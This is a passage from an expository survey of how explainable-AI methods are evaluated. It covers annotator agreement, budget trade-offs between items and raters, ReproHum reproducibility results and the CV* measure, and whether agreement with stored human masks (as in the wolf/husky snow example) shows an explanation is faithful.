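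The lowest α, −0.043, is misleading in a different way. It comes from two people who rated the coherence of fact-check justifications from 0 to 10. Their scores were within one point of each other 92% of the time, but almost all the scores fell in a narrow range, so chance alone would have produced close agreement. A low α can therefore mean that raters disagree or that the items hardly differ, and readers need the raw differences between raters' scores to tell which.

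Some stored sets have too few annotators to measure agreement. For *MFTCXplain* (2025), which covers hate speech in several languages, two people marked the words that carry moral sentiment in each Portuguese tweet, but only one person did so in each of the other languages.

Mohseni and colleagues had ten annotators per item but do not report α. Others could estimate it from the published masks if the stored grey levels still show how many of the ten people marked each pixel, since that count gives the number of pairs who disagreed. However, the estimate would be too high for the photographs, because clipping set every disputed background pixel to zero, as if all ten annotators had left it unmarked.

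### More items or more annotators?

A team with a fixed budget has to choose between many items with few judgements each and few items with many judgements each. In a live study that aims to find a method's average rating, the arithmetic favours more items. With N items and m ratings per item, the variance of the average is:

variance = (item variance)/N + (rater variance)/(N × m)

Item variance measures how much the quality of the explanations differs between images, and rater variance measures how much people differ about the same image. The budget fixes the total number of ratings, N × m, so the rater variance term is the same however the team divides the ratings. The item variance term shrinks as N grows.

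The cat and dog study has 2,000 ratings on a ten-point scale. If the item variance is 1 and the rater variance is 4, then with 100 images and 20 ratings each, the variance of the mean score is 0.012 and its standard error is 0.11 points. With 2,000 images and one rating each, the wages are the same, but the variance falls to 0.0025 and the standard error to 0.05 points, less than half as much.

The conclusion changes if each item has its own cost, such as an expert's time to select and prepare a scan. If preparing an item costs c and a rating costs r, the best number of ratings per item is:

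m = √( (c/r) × (rater variance)/(item variance) )

With the variances above, $0.50 to prepare an item and $0.02 per rating, m is 10.

Two experiments support spreading a rating budget over more items rather than collecting more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) used expert ratings of machine translations to simulate many small studies, and measured how often two studies ranked the translation systems in the same order. One rating on each of n documents gave more stable rankings than two ratings on each of n/2 documents. The data had at most three ratings per item, so the experiment cannot show what happens with ten.

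*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) studies how to predict a panel of annotators' votes when only some are known. On a collection of conversations labelled for emotion, one additional vote on an item reduced the prediction error by 0.583, and the next by only 0.221. In all 15 budget settings, spreading the budget over more items did better than concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14. The paper warns against treating this as a universal rule.

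The variance formula assumes that errors in different ratings are independent, but they are correlated when one harsh rater judges 100 items, and giving that rater more items will not remove the harshness. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect with a dataset of social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20. They simulated two models, one whose answers followed the human ratings and one with 30% of its answers changed at random. To show that the first model was significantly more accurate, 500 ratings were enough when they ignored who had rated what, but it took 2,500 when they kept the batches together. A budget that assumes independent ratings can therefore be several times too small.

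Collecting only a few ratings per item also fails when the researcher needs a reliable figure for each item. Mohseni and colleagues correlated ratings with mask scores image by image, so they had good reason to collect 20 ratings per image. With one rating per image, noise would have hidden much of the relationship.

### Why a mask needs more annotators

Noise in a mask is harder to remove than noise in an average rating. If one image's ratings are too high by chance and another's are too low, the errors cancel in the average. A mask score adds up the absolute differences between the saliency map and the mask, so mask values that are too high and values that are too low can both increase the total, and the errors accumulate.

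The noise is greatest where people are evenly split. If half of all people would mark a pixel, the share who mark it in a sample of m annotators has a standard error of √(0.25/m). The error is 0.16 with ten annotators and 0.29 with three, and halving it takes four times as many people.

Suppose one saliency map gives such a pixel 0.5, which is the true share, and another gives it 0.7. The table shows each map's average error.

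| Annotators | Standard error of the mask | Error of the map at 0.5 | Error of the map at 0.7 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.123 | 0.213 | 0.090 |
| 40 | 0.08 | 0.063 | 0.200 | 0.138 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

With three annotators, the correct map is barely distinguishable from the wrong one, and with ten, the difference is still less than half of what it should be. Annotating more images would not solve this, because the same penalty applies to the contested pixels in every image. Mohseni and colleagues spent $600 in wages on ten annotators for 1,500 items. The same amount would have paid for 40 annotators on 375 items, which would have made the scores better at separating good maps from bad ones at contested pixels, but over a much narrower range of objects and texts.

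Simulations based on real ratings suggest the same. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) fitted a simulator to five sets of human ratings and tried many ways of dividing fixed budgets between items and raters. As in the later study, they aimed to detect which of two models was closer to the human ratings. One of their measures, total variation, adds up the gaps between the shares of people and of model responses that gave each answer. For a yes-or-no mark, this total is twice the gap used in a mask score.

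In every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, and the smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than ten raters per item. Measures like total variation benefited most from extra raters. Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that a team should add items if it only wants to know whether a model matches the majority, and add raters if it wants to capture the range of opinion. They consider the usual one to five raters per item often too few.

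The 2026 simulations by Pandita and colleagues, which tracked each rater, gave larger numbers. For mean absolute error, the smallest sufficient budget used 20 raters per item for toxic comments and 100 for chatbot conversations rated for safety. Ten annotators for a graded mask is low by this standard, but toxicity and safety are more controversial than photographs of cats. Annotators don't mark the sky as part of the explanation for a cat, for example, and pixels on which everyone agrees have no sampling noise. The right number depends on how much of the image annotators disagree about, which a team can find out cheaply by running a pilot with many annotators on a few images.

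### Error or a real difference between people

Averaging makes sense if all annotators aim at the same answer and miss it slightly, but less sense if they have different answers. If half the annotators circle only a cat's face and the other half circle only its body, the averaged mask is 0.5 everywhere on the cat. A saliency map of 0.5 everywhere on the cat gets a perfect score, although no annotator drew anything like it. A map that reproduces either group's drawing exactly is off by 0.5 at every pixel of the cat. Adding annotators would make the averaged mask more precise, but it still wouldn't match what any of them thought.

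A majority vote hides more of the disagreement between annotators than an average does. Muscato and colleagues show the words that three people marked in a post attacking supporters of immigration. Two labelled it hate speech, and both marked "illegal". The third labelled it offensive, left out "illegal", and marked "culture", "refugees" and "idiot", which the others had not. The majority vote is identical to the markings of one of the first two people, and drops "idiot". If a model called the post offensive because of that word, an explanation that accurately highlighted it would lose points. An average would keep "idiot" at 0.33, but it would not show that the person who marked it had also chosen a different label.

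Muscato and colleagues treat disagreement between annotators as reflecting different perspectives rather than noise, though they accept that some of it comes from mistakes and unreliable annotators. One way to separate the two is to ask the same people to mark the same items again some weeks later. People who contradict their earlier marks are careless or unsure, while those who repeat marks that differ from everyone else's probably have a different view.

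It also matters whether the question has a right answer. In the lung scans that Zhang and colleagues reused, up to four radiologists had looked for nodules, and the benchmark counts a nodule as present if at least half of them agreed. When four radiologists split evenly, two of them are wrong, because the patient either has a nodule or doesn't. It is therefore reasonable to treat their disagreement as error, although the stored label doesn't show whether two radiologists or all four saw the nodule. Disagreement over whether a cat's ears explain the label "cat" is different, because no comparable fact settles it.

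Some disagreement between annotators comes from unclear instructions. The two radiologists in *MedTutor* had an α of 0.661 for textbook summaries but 0.048 for multiple-choice questions, and the paper suggests that raters needed more detailed guidelines for the questions. Mohseni and colleagues asked for areas that "explain" an object, which could mean the parts needed to recognise it or the parts most typical of it. If annotators understood the request differently, clearer wording would help more than more annotators.

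If the differences are real, the choice of annotators affects the mask as much as their number. *Who and What?* (2026) points out that representing a whole population takes many annotators per item, and that requiring so many annotations could exclude research groups with little funding. It recommends analysing existing datasets to find which kinds of item divide which kinds of people, and spending the budget on those items and people. This analysis is possible only if a dataset's creators publish each person's marks separately, which adds almost nothing to the cost of collecting them.

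## Do live human ratings give the same result when they are repeated?

A live rating study needs new raters each time someone runs it, and they may disagree with the first group. In 2024 two laboratories tested this by repeating a study of written explanations with their own raters. One laboratory got the same ranking as the original study, but the other ranked last the explanation that the original had ranked first.

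### The fact-checking study

In *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) trained models to check political claims and explain the verdicts. Their data came from PolitiFact, a website whose journalists publish a long report on each claim and a short justification of their verdict. The models explained each verdict by picking four sentences from the report.

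The researchers compared three explanations for each claim: the journalists' own justification and the outputs of two models. The "separate" model had learned only to pick sentences resembling such justifications, while the "joint" model had learned to predict the verdict at the same time.

For example, one claim was that a member of Congress was the most absent in the Wisconsin delegation and had missed nearly 17% of votes in one quarter of 2012. The separate model's explanation ended with the unanswered question of whether she really was the most absent. The joint model's explanation confirmed that she was easily the most absent that quarter and added that she had missed 6.98% of votes over the full session.

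Three annotators, all colleagues of the researchers with experience of fact-checking tasks, ranked the explanations for 40 randomly chosen claims without knowing where each explanation came from. They used four criteria. The two laboratories later repeated one of these, completeness, which the paper calls "coverage". An explanation is complete if it includes every point that is important to the fact-check. Annotators could give two explanations the same rank if they seemed equally good.

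On completeness, the journalists' justifications had the best average rank, 1.48, followed by the joint model with 1.68 and the separate model with 1.89. The annotators did not agree well, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.26 for completeness and −0.1 for whether an explanation contradicted the claim or the fact-check. Atanasova and colleagues thought the task might be too difficult for people.

### Two repeats with different results

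The repeats were part of ReproHum, a project in which pairs of laboratories rerun published human evaluations of language-processing systems. Both laboratories in a pair get the same materials, and neither contacts the other or the original researchers. Belz and Thomson (2024) collected that year's results in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*.

Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, ran the first repeat. They recruited three PhD students who had worked on fact-checking or related tasks, and paid each £15 for about 75 minutes. The students ranked explanations of the same 40 claims. A team at Peking University ran the second repeat, also with three raters. The table gives the average ranks (1 is best) that Belz and Thomson report, and CV*, a measure of the spread of those ranks.

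| Explanation | Original | First repeat | Second repeat | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists' justification | 1.48 | 1.62 | 2.18 | 59.58 |
| Joint model | 1.68 | 1.78 | 1.62 | 14.25 |
| Separate model | 1.89 | 2.05 | 1.93 | 10.64 |

(Loakman and Lin's own report gives slightly different averages for the first repeat, 1.58, 1.83 and 2.03, in the same order.)

The first repeat ranked the three explanations in the same order as the original study, and its average ranks correlated with the original ones at 0.99. The second repeat kept the order of only one of the three pairs, and its correlation was −0.43. Neither correlation is strong evidence, because each comes from only three points. Three explanations can be ranked in six ways, so a random ranking would have a one-in-six chance of matching the original.

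Both repeats ranked the joint model above the separate model. This comparison mattered most to Atanasova and colleagues because they proposed training the two tasks together. All three original annotators favoured the joint model on average, and so did all three of Loakman and Lin's raters. The second repeat overturned only the journalists' first place in the original ranking.

Atanasova and colleagues had also scored the two models with ROUGE, a program that counts the words and phrases an explanation shares with the journalists' justification. The separate model scored slightly higher, 35.70 to 35.13 on the simplest version of ROUGE. These scores will be the same every time because ROUGE compares the explanations with stored human text. Three panels of people in three laboratories ranked the other model higher, so the live ratings on this question were repeatable but disagreed with ROUGE.

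### Why the second laboratory disagreed

Random errors by the raters are unlikely to explain the change between the two studies. The original annotators ranked the journalists' text 0.20 ranks ahead of the joint model's, while the Peking raters ranked it 0.56 behind, a change of 0.76. Two ranks on a three-point scale differ by at most 2, so the standard deviation of the difference cannot be much more than 2. With about 120 independent rankings in each study, the standard error of the change would be at most 0.26, and the observed change is nearly three times that.

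The rankings were not independent, because each of the three raters supplied a third of them. One rater with an unusual idea of completeness could move the average a long way, and three raters who shared that idea could reverse the result.

Raters had some reason to disagree about the journalists' justifications. The people who built the dataset had removed sentences that gave away the verdict, and this sometimes left little text. In one example, all that remained was a question about how well a US Senate candidate had done with his mortgage figures, and a restatement of his claim. A rater who applied the definition of completeness strictly would rank that text last, but one impressed by fluent writing might not.

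Other laboratories in the 2024 exercise had similar trouble. Reiter (2024) reports in *human eval subjects must understand the task* that participants often remarked that raters interpret a fuzzy or complicated task in different ways if they don't get enough instruction. Loakman and Lin's raters received a one-sentence definition and some examples of how to enter ranks, but no example of a complete or incomplete explanation.

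A second experiment in the original paper gives some support to the paper's ranking. Annotators read one explanation at a time and decided whether the claim was true or false. Two annotators agreed on the correct answer for 40% of the journalists' justifications, 30% of the joint model's explanations and 24% of the separate model's. But they also disagreed most often about the journalists' justifications (47%), and neither laboratory repeated this experiment.

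The case also shows that averages of live ratings can be hard to recompute. Both laboratories had the original annotators' raw responses, but Belz and Thomson report that neither team reproduced the published averages or matched the other team's. Some annotators had judged about 80 items and others only 39, with gaps, so recalculating the averages meant deciding which responses to include. Loakman and Lin's figures were within 0.01 of the published ones, so this discrepancy does not explain the reversal.

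### How CV* measures the difference between scores

CV* is a coefficient of variation, which expresses the spread of several results as a percentage of their average. It belongs to a framework for assessing reproducibility that Belz (2025) describes in *QRA++*. *RecourseBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that tell people how to change an unfavourable automated decision, also uses it and gives the formula:

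CV* = (1 + 1/(4n)) × s*/|m|

Here n is the number of results, m is their mean and s* is their standard deviation, corrected because small samples tend to underestimate it. With three results, the correction divides the ordinary standard deviation by 0.886. Researchers usually multiply CV* by 100.

The three average ranks for the journalists' justifications are 1.48, 1.62 and 2.18. The best possible rank is 1, so subtracting 1 from each gives 0.48, 0.62 and 1.18. These have a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.370, or 0.418 after the correction. CV* is therefore (1 + 1/12) × 0.418/0.76 = 0.596, or 59.6%.

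Belz and Thomson describe CV* values up to about 10 as good reproducibility, 10 to 30 as medium and anything higher as poor. Physical measurements can be much more reproducible. In *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021), seven weighings of an ancient neck ring have a CV* of 2.61.

The subtraction matters because a coefficient of variation suits only scales with a meaningful zero, as *Metric Hub* (2026) points out. Without the subtraction, the standard deviation stays the same but the mean rises to 1.76, so CV* falls to 25.7 and the same disagreement counts as medium instead of poor.

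Subtracting 1 only partly solves the problem, because ranks have no natural zero. We could equally count upwards from the worst rank, so that third place gets 0 and first place gets 2. The journalists' three results would then be 1.52, 1.38 and 0.82, and their CV* would be 36.5. The standard calculation makes the same change look larger for an explanation near the top of the ranking than for one near the bottom.

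CV* also doesn't reflect the size of the difference between two results when one of them is zero. With two results, the formula reduces to about 199.4 times their difference divided by their sum, so zero compared with any other number gives 199.4. In another experiment that ReproHum repeated, two researchers had counted repetitions in the output of six versions of a text-writing system and found none for three of them. The second team found 9, 10 and 13 for those three versions, and all three comparisons have a CV* of 199.4.

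### Results from other repeated evaluations

These repeats appeared in ReproNLP, a series of exercises that provides many more cases. The table shows a selection from the 2024 report and the next one, *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025). Where two laboratories repeated an experiment, the table gives both results. The CV* column averages over the systems in each experiment, and values based on two studies are not directly comparable with values based on three.

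| What people judged | Raters in the original and each repeat | Correlation with the original | Pairs in the same order | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries in another language | 7, 7 | 0.99 | 6 of 6 | 1.1 |
| Whether paraphrases keep the meaning | unknown, 120, 120 | 0.99 and 0.99 | 6 of 6 and 6 of 6 | 4.1 |
| Ease of understanding medical texts | 98, 40 | 0.98 | 6 of 6 | 6.0 |
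| Fluency of scientific definitions | 2, 2, 2 | 0.95 and 0.99 | 3 of 3 and 3 of 3 | 26.9 |
| Completeness of fact-check explanations | 3, 3, 3 | 0.99 and −0.43 | 3 of 3 and 1 of 3 | 28.2 |
| Whether restyled sentences keep the meaning | 6, 6 | 0.32 | 6 of 15 | 29.9 |
| Overall quality of document summaries | 4, 4, 4 | 1 and −1 | 1 of 1 and 0 of 1 | 33.9 |
| Informativeness of meeting summaries | 4, 4, 4 | 0.01 and 0.99 | 12 of 21 and 18 of 21 | 55.5 |
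| Factual errors in scientific definitions | 2, 2 | −0.33 | 1 of 3 | 58.7 |

The fact-checking study is near the middle. Its two repeats contradicted each other, which isn't unusual, since the laboratories that repeated the meeting-summary and document-summary studies also got conflicting results. ReproHum laboratories completed 22 repeats for the two reports, including some that the table leaves out. These repeats kept 116 of 154 pairs (75%) in the original order, compared with about half expected from guessing. Eleven of the 22 repeats kept every pair in the original order.

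The reversal in the experiment on document summaries matters less than some others. People compared only two systems, and the laboratory whose results reversed their order found average ranks of 1.49 and 1.46, so it would be fairer to call the result a tie.

The reversal for factual errors is more serious. Two raters looked for mistakes in definitions from three systems, and could use the internet to check them. The original raters agreed that there was an error in 16% of the first system's definitions, 33% of the second's and 67% of the third's. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the large difference between the systems disappeared. Checking a definition is harder than judging whether it reads well, and Belz and colleagues observe that results for demanding tasks tend to repeat less well. The change is still surprising, because judgements of fact ought to depend less on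 taste than judgements of fluency do.

They also found that experiments with more raters tend to have a lower CV*. Of 14 experiments with at least seven raters, 13 had a CV* under 23. It is hard to know how much the number of raters contributed, because the largest panels often had easy tasks, such as choosing the closer of two paraphrases. Three experiments with only three raters also had low CV* values, between 2.8 and 9.9.

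When repeated ratings contradict each other, the organisers have begun to check which result matches the output of language models. A third and fourth human panel would give more direct evidence but cost more.

### Scores change more than rankings

The experiment on the fluency of definitions has a fairly high CV*, although both repeats reproduced its ranking perfectly. In one of them, *ReproHum #0033-3* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2024), the raters were stricter with all three systems. On a scale from 1 to 4, the average scores were 3.71, 3.20 and 2.33 in the original and 3.02, 2.40 and 1.81 in the repeat.

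When ratings of question-and-answer pairs for children's stories were repeated twice, both repeats also kept the original order of the three sets of pairs. The averages were close to the original in one repeat and 0.57 to 0.94 points lower on a five-point scale in the other.

Belz and colleagues write that they have never seen the opposite result, where scores barely change but the ranking changes greatly, in a whole experiment. They wouldn't expect to, because when scores hardly change, systems are unlikely to swap places unless their original scores were almost equal.

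For most purposes, researchers need only the ranking, because they want to know which explanation method is better. But because the overall level of the scores changed between the original study and the repeat, it is risky to compare live ratings across papers. The second-best system in the original fluency study scored 3.20, and the best system in Li and colleagues' repeat scored 3.02. Someone comparing these two scores would conclude that the worse system was more fluent.

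A team with a new explanation method therefore cannot rely on published ratings of older methods. It has to pay its own raters to judge the older explanations alongside the new ones. A stored annotation set avoids this problem, whether or not its marks are right, because teams working years apart can score their methods against the same marks with the same formula.

Even within one study, a shift in all the scores can affect the conclusions. In one repeat of the meeting summaries experiment, the human-written summary kept nearly the same score (4.70 and 4.60 out of 5), while the six automatic ones fell by 0.84 to 1.48 points. The ranking was similar, but the automatic summaries looked much further behind the human-written one. In the other repeat, the human-written summary dropped to 2.40 and came third. So in two separate experiments, one of the two laboratories contradicted the original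 finding that human-written text was best. Researchers often include human-written text as a standard they assume raters will recognise, and these results suggest they should test that assumption.

### Studies that nobody could repeat

These results come from the minority of studies that could be repeated. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) report in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* that, of the papers they considered for ReproHum, only 13% had human evaluations with low enough barriers to repeating them and enough obtainable information. All but one of the experiments they then selected turned out to have flaws.

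The share of pairs that kept their order, 75%, may be higher than is typical for human evaluation in general. The original researchers had agreed to take part and had supplied detailed information about their experiments, and the organisers settled anything that was still unclear. A laboratory that had only the published paper would have to guess more, which would add to the differences between results.

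The organisers found exact repetition impossible. In the experiments they reported in 2023, they tried to resolve every uncertainty about the original procedure. They stopped doing this in later experiments because they thought an evaluation should give similar results despite minor differences in how people run it. That standard is reasonable for explanations too. If a method's advantage disappears when the spreadsheet looks slightly different, a developer should not count on that advantage among real users.

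Poor records are a long-standing problem. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers on evaluation in language processing and lists incomplete documentation, flawed execution and unstable rankings among the recurring concerns. Some user studies in explainability do not even report how many people took part. A stored annotation set avoids part of this problem because later users need only the marks and the scoring program. To collect the marks again, they would still need a full record of the instructions and annotators.

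### How much this applies to explanations

Belz and colleagues list 26 repeated experiments from 2023 to 2025. The fact-checking study is the only one in which people judged explanations of a verdict. The others concern summaries, paraphrases, speech and similar output. They show something about how people rate text, but heatmaps raise other questions, such as how much colour outside the object a rater will accept.

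Mohseni et al. and Zhao et al. both found that people tolerate extra background in saliency maps. Neither group repeated the other's experiment, so their agreement does not show whether a second panel of raters would give the same heatmaps the same scores or rank two explanation methods the same way.

Studies in which people use an explanation may differ in reproducibility from studies in which they rate it. In forward simulation, for example, participants predict the model's output, and the researcher can check each prediction against the actual output. Strict and lenient participants are scored against the same correct answer, so average scores should shift less than the fluency ratings did. This may not hold, however, because the experiment on factual errors also asked a question with correct answers, and its result was not reproduced.

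Raters may now use a language model to do the task for them, which could make results less repeatable. Reiter says researchers have to prevent participants from using ChatGPT or clicking at random, and recommends attention checks, careful selection of participants and, where possible, in-person experiments with people the researchers know.

Random clicking adds noise, so two studies with a lot of it would get different results. Chatbot use can have the opposite effect. If many workers in both studies paste the question into the same chatbot, the results may match closely because they come from the same model, and the match would then be little evidence of how people judge explanations. The risk is especially high for written explanations because they are easy to paste.

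Stored annotations can have the same problem, since annotators may use AI tools while making them. Sets collected before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, such as Mohseni and colleagues' masks, are less exposed to it than new sets collected without extra checks. Anyone who repeats their annotation task today would have to make sure that differences from the old marks come from the annotators and not from their software.

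### Collecting the stored annotations again

Recomputing a stored score reuses the original annotations, so it is not a fair comparison with repeating a live study. If one of the ten people who annotated a mask misunderstood the task, that error affects every score computed from the mask. A fair comparison would require recruiting ten new annotators, building a second mask and scoring the same explanations again.

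The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in psychological testing, gives an idea of what to expect. It predicts the correlation R between the average judgements of two panels of m people from the correlation r between two individuals:

R = (m × r)/(1 + (m − 1) × r)

Krippendorff's α can serve as a rough value for r. In the fact-checking study α was 0.26, so two panels of three should correlate at about 0.51. Loakman and Lin compared their raters' average rank for each individual explanation with the original one and found a correlation of 0.54. (This is much lower than 0.99 because that figure compares averages over all 40 claims, in which most of the noise cancels out.)

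The formula gives the same prediction whether or not the judgements are stored. For the words that people marked in HateXplain, where α was 0.49, it predicts a correlation of 0.74 between two panels of three annotators and 0.91 between two panels of ten. Stored marks may well repeat better than the fact-checking ranks did, but that would be because of higher agreement and more people. The formula predicts that the fact-checking ranks would also repeat better with ten raters instead of three, with a correlation of 0.78.

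These predictions assume that the second panel resembles the first and understands the task in the same way. The Peking result shows that this assumption can fail badly, and annotators asked to circle the areas that "explain" a cat could also interpret the request differently from one another.

One team has tried the full test on a stored set of labels, though for sentiment rather than explanations. Belz and Thomson report that Sasidharan Nair and colleagues took comments that mix Malayalam and English and had new people label each one as positive, negative, mixed, neutral or not Malayalam.

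| Label | Original | New annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 565 | 626 |
| Negative | 138 | 162 |
| Mixed feelings | 70 | 144 |
| Neutral | 398 | 327 |
| Not Malayalam | 177 | 89 |

Both columns add up to 1,348 comments. Three labels gained a total of 159 comments and the other two lost 159, so at least 159 comments, or about 12%, changed label. The true share could be much higher, since a comment that moved from positive to negative cancels out one that moved the other way. The average CV* for the counts was 36, which is considered poor and is worse than for the fact-checking ranks. The number of comments labelled as not in Malayalam fell by half, even though that label seems the least subjective.

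The team then evaluated two sentiment classifiers with each set of labels. To separate the effect of the labels from that of rebuilding the classifiers, they first compared their rebuilt classifiers with the published results on the original labels. For the simpler classifier, the average CV* of the accuracy scores was 7.7 when only the software differed and 47.7 when only the labels differed. For the other classifier, BERT, the values were 22.7 and 24.1, so changing the labels moved its scores about as much as changing the software.

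BERT still ranked first with both sets of labels, on both of the team's overall averages. Much as with the live ratings of fluency, the scores changed but the ranking stayed the same. Because only two classifiers were ranked, this is weak evidence that rankings from stored sets are stable in general. It does show that being able to recompute a score exactly doesn't indicate how much the score would change with new annotators.

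The same test on Mohseni and colleagues' masks, with ten new drawings for each of 100 photographs, would cost $40 in wages at the rates they paid. At a pixel that half of all people would mark, two independent ten-person masks would typically differ by about 0.22, so scores would change a little. It would be more useful to check whether several explanation methods ranked in the same order with the new masks, because ReproHum judged the live ratings by that standard.

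## Does agreement with stored annotations show that an explanation is good?

If ten new annotators drew exactly the same masks as the first ten, scores from the stored set would be replicable as well as recomputable. A wrong explanation could still score higher than a right one, because a mask records what people consider relevant and a classifier may rely on something else.

### The classifier that relied on snow

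The wolf and husky classifier comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They trained it on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. When it misclassified a husky in the snow as a wolf, LIME highlighted the snow.

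Suppose the photograph has 100 pixels. The husky fills 30, the snow 40 and trees the other 30. The table compares three saliency maps with an outline of the husky.

| Highlighted area | Score (1 − MAE) | IoU | Describes the classifier correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the snow | 0.30 | 0 | Yes |
| The whole husky | 1.00 | 1 | No |
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0 | No |

The only correct map gets the lowest score, well below a blank one.

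This happens because the score depends only on the map and the mask, and the mask contains no information about the classifier. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes this objection to every metric that compares explanations with prior human knowledge. Retraining the classifier on better photographs so that it relied on the animal would change neither the mask nor the map that scores best.

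A high agreement score cannot distinguish a faithful map of a good classifier from the output of a program that outlines animals without running the classifier. A low score may result from a flaw in either the map or the classifier. *Interpretability is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2024) points out that people may also be wrong about which parts of the input matter.

The problem also arises with classifiers that nobody has sabotaged. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which introduces a heatmap method, reports a faithful map that matched the annotated region poorly because the model relied on the surroundings.

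### Does a better match come with a better model?

The snow example would matter less if models usually relied on the right evidence when their maps matched human marks. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (*Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026) tested this by training models to produce matching maps. They pasted pictures of clothes onto photographic backgrounds and added a shortcut that often gave away the answer: a coloured square in the corner, a background typical of the class, or a tint over the whole image. In the most extreme version, the shortcut indicated the correct class 95% of the time.

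One type of training penalized the model when its saliency map put importance outside the object or differed from the object's mask. This increased the share of importance on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average. However, when the researchers made the shortcut random, so that it no longer helped, accuracy improved by at most 1.6 points on average. Another type of training did not penalize the maps but added images containing only the object. It improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Training can therefore make a model's maps agree much better with stored masks while barely improving its accuracy when the shortcut no longer helps.

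The images were small and artificial, but there is similar evidence for text. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. For each explanation, they measured how much its highlighted words overlapped with words that people had marked, and how often the highlighted words preserved the model's answer better than random words did. In three language models, with about 400 examples each, the correlation between the two measures was below 0.04.

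That is weaker evidence than it looks, because their measure of faithfulness was unstable. For one model, the explanation's words beat random words 86.4% of the time when the researchers deleted the rest of the text, but 42.6% when they replaced it with words from other examples. Noise like this would hide a real correlation. The experiment also had only an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, so it can't exclude a weak correlation. The models were small by current standards, and one, GPT-2, dates from 2019.

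### When plausibility matters

One good reason for a developer to care about plausibility is that people may distrust a classifier that works well if its maps make no sense to them. A hospital that wants doctors to use an accurate system needs to know whether they will find its explanations reasonable, and stored annotations from similar doctors could help to predict that.

But acceptance is desirable only if the system deserves it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) that users want to understand a decision, not to be persuaded that it is correct. For this reason, they consider pursuing plausibility an ethical issue.

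The risk is clearest for written explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate component learns to write explanations by imitating human ones. Its explanations will tend to sound right, but nothing in the training ensures that they describe how the system reached its decision. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that research on large language models also favours plausibility over faithfulness, partly because of how developers train the models.

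The other reason is that an implausible explanation can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the husky classifier's predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. At first, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The study had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some students might have changed their minds anyway, but the change is large.

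*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) recommends a similar check on a larger scale. It reports that recent vision models align less well with human attention than earlier ones did and urges developers to consider this alignment so that their models rely less on misleading cues.

This use of plausibility works only if the explanations are faithful. If LIME had highlighted the husky's face, the students would have had less reason to suspect the snow. Nauta and colleagues cite the view that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable tests the model and not the explanation. The husky experiment fits this view well, because the students relied on LIME's correct explanations to learn that the classifier was bad.

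Agreement with stored annotations can therefore help show whether people will accept an explanation, as defenders of plausibility argue. It can also help show whether a model uses sensible evidence, if a separate test has shown that the model's explanation maps are faithful. But the critics are right that it cannot show which explanation method describes a model best unless the researcher already knows that the model relies on the annotated area.

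### Do the scores predict what people can do?

A score that doesn't measure faithfulness could still be useful if it predicted how much an explanation helps people. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this with stored human annotations, which were boxes that people had drawn around objects in ImageNet photographs. They asked 320 lay users to decide whether a classifier's label for a photograph was correct. Each user saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and most also saw a heatmap or another visual aid.

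For Grad-CAM heatmaps of everyday photographs, the correlations between users' accuracy and three measures of overlap with the boxes were between 0.15 and 0.22. For the other combinations of heatmap and dataset, they were between −0.12 and 0.07.

These figures probably understate the link, because only about two users judged each image with each type of heatmap, which makes the accuracy for each image very noisy. There was also little benefit from the heatmaps to predict. On everyday photographs, users were right 72.6% of the time with Grad-CAM, 72.4% with no heatmap, and 72.1% with heatmaps from PoolNet, a program that finds the most prominent object without access to the classifier. People can usually tell whether a photograph shows a windmill without a heatmap. The classifier, ResNet-34, also dates from 2015, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

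Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*, chose a task in which people depended more on the explanation. They took photographs of angry and happy faces and hid everything except the pixels that a saliency method ranked highest, showing from 5% to 60% of the image. Sixty-two crowdworkers each named the emotion in 300 of these images. The researchers also gave the masked images to the classifier and used its performance as an automated score.

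People did best with guided backpropagation, next best with layer-wise relevance propagation and worst with the plain gradient. The differences were greatest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. The automated score gave no consistent ranking, and at some mask sizes the plain gradient scored best. The researchers concluded that metrics that involve people are not correlated with automated metrics.

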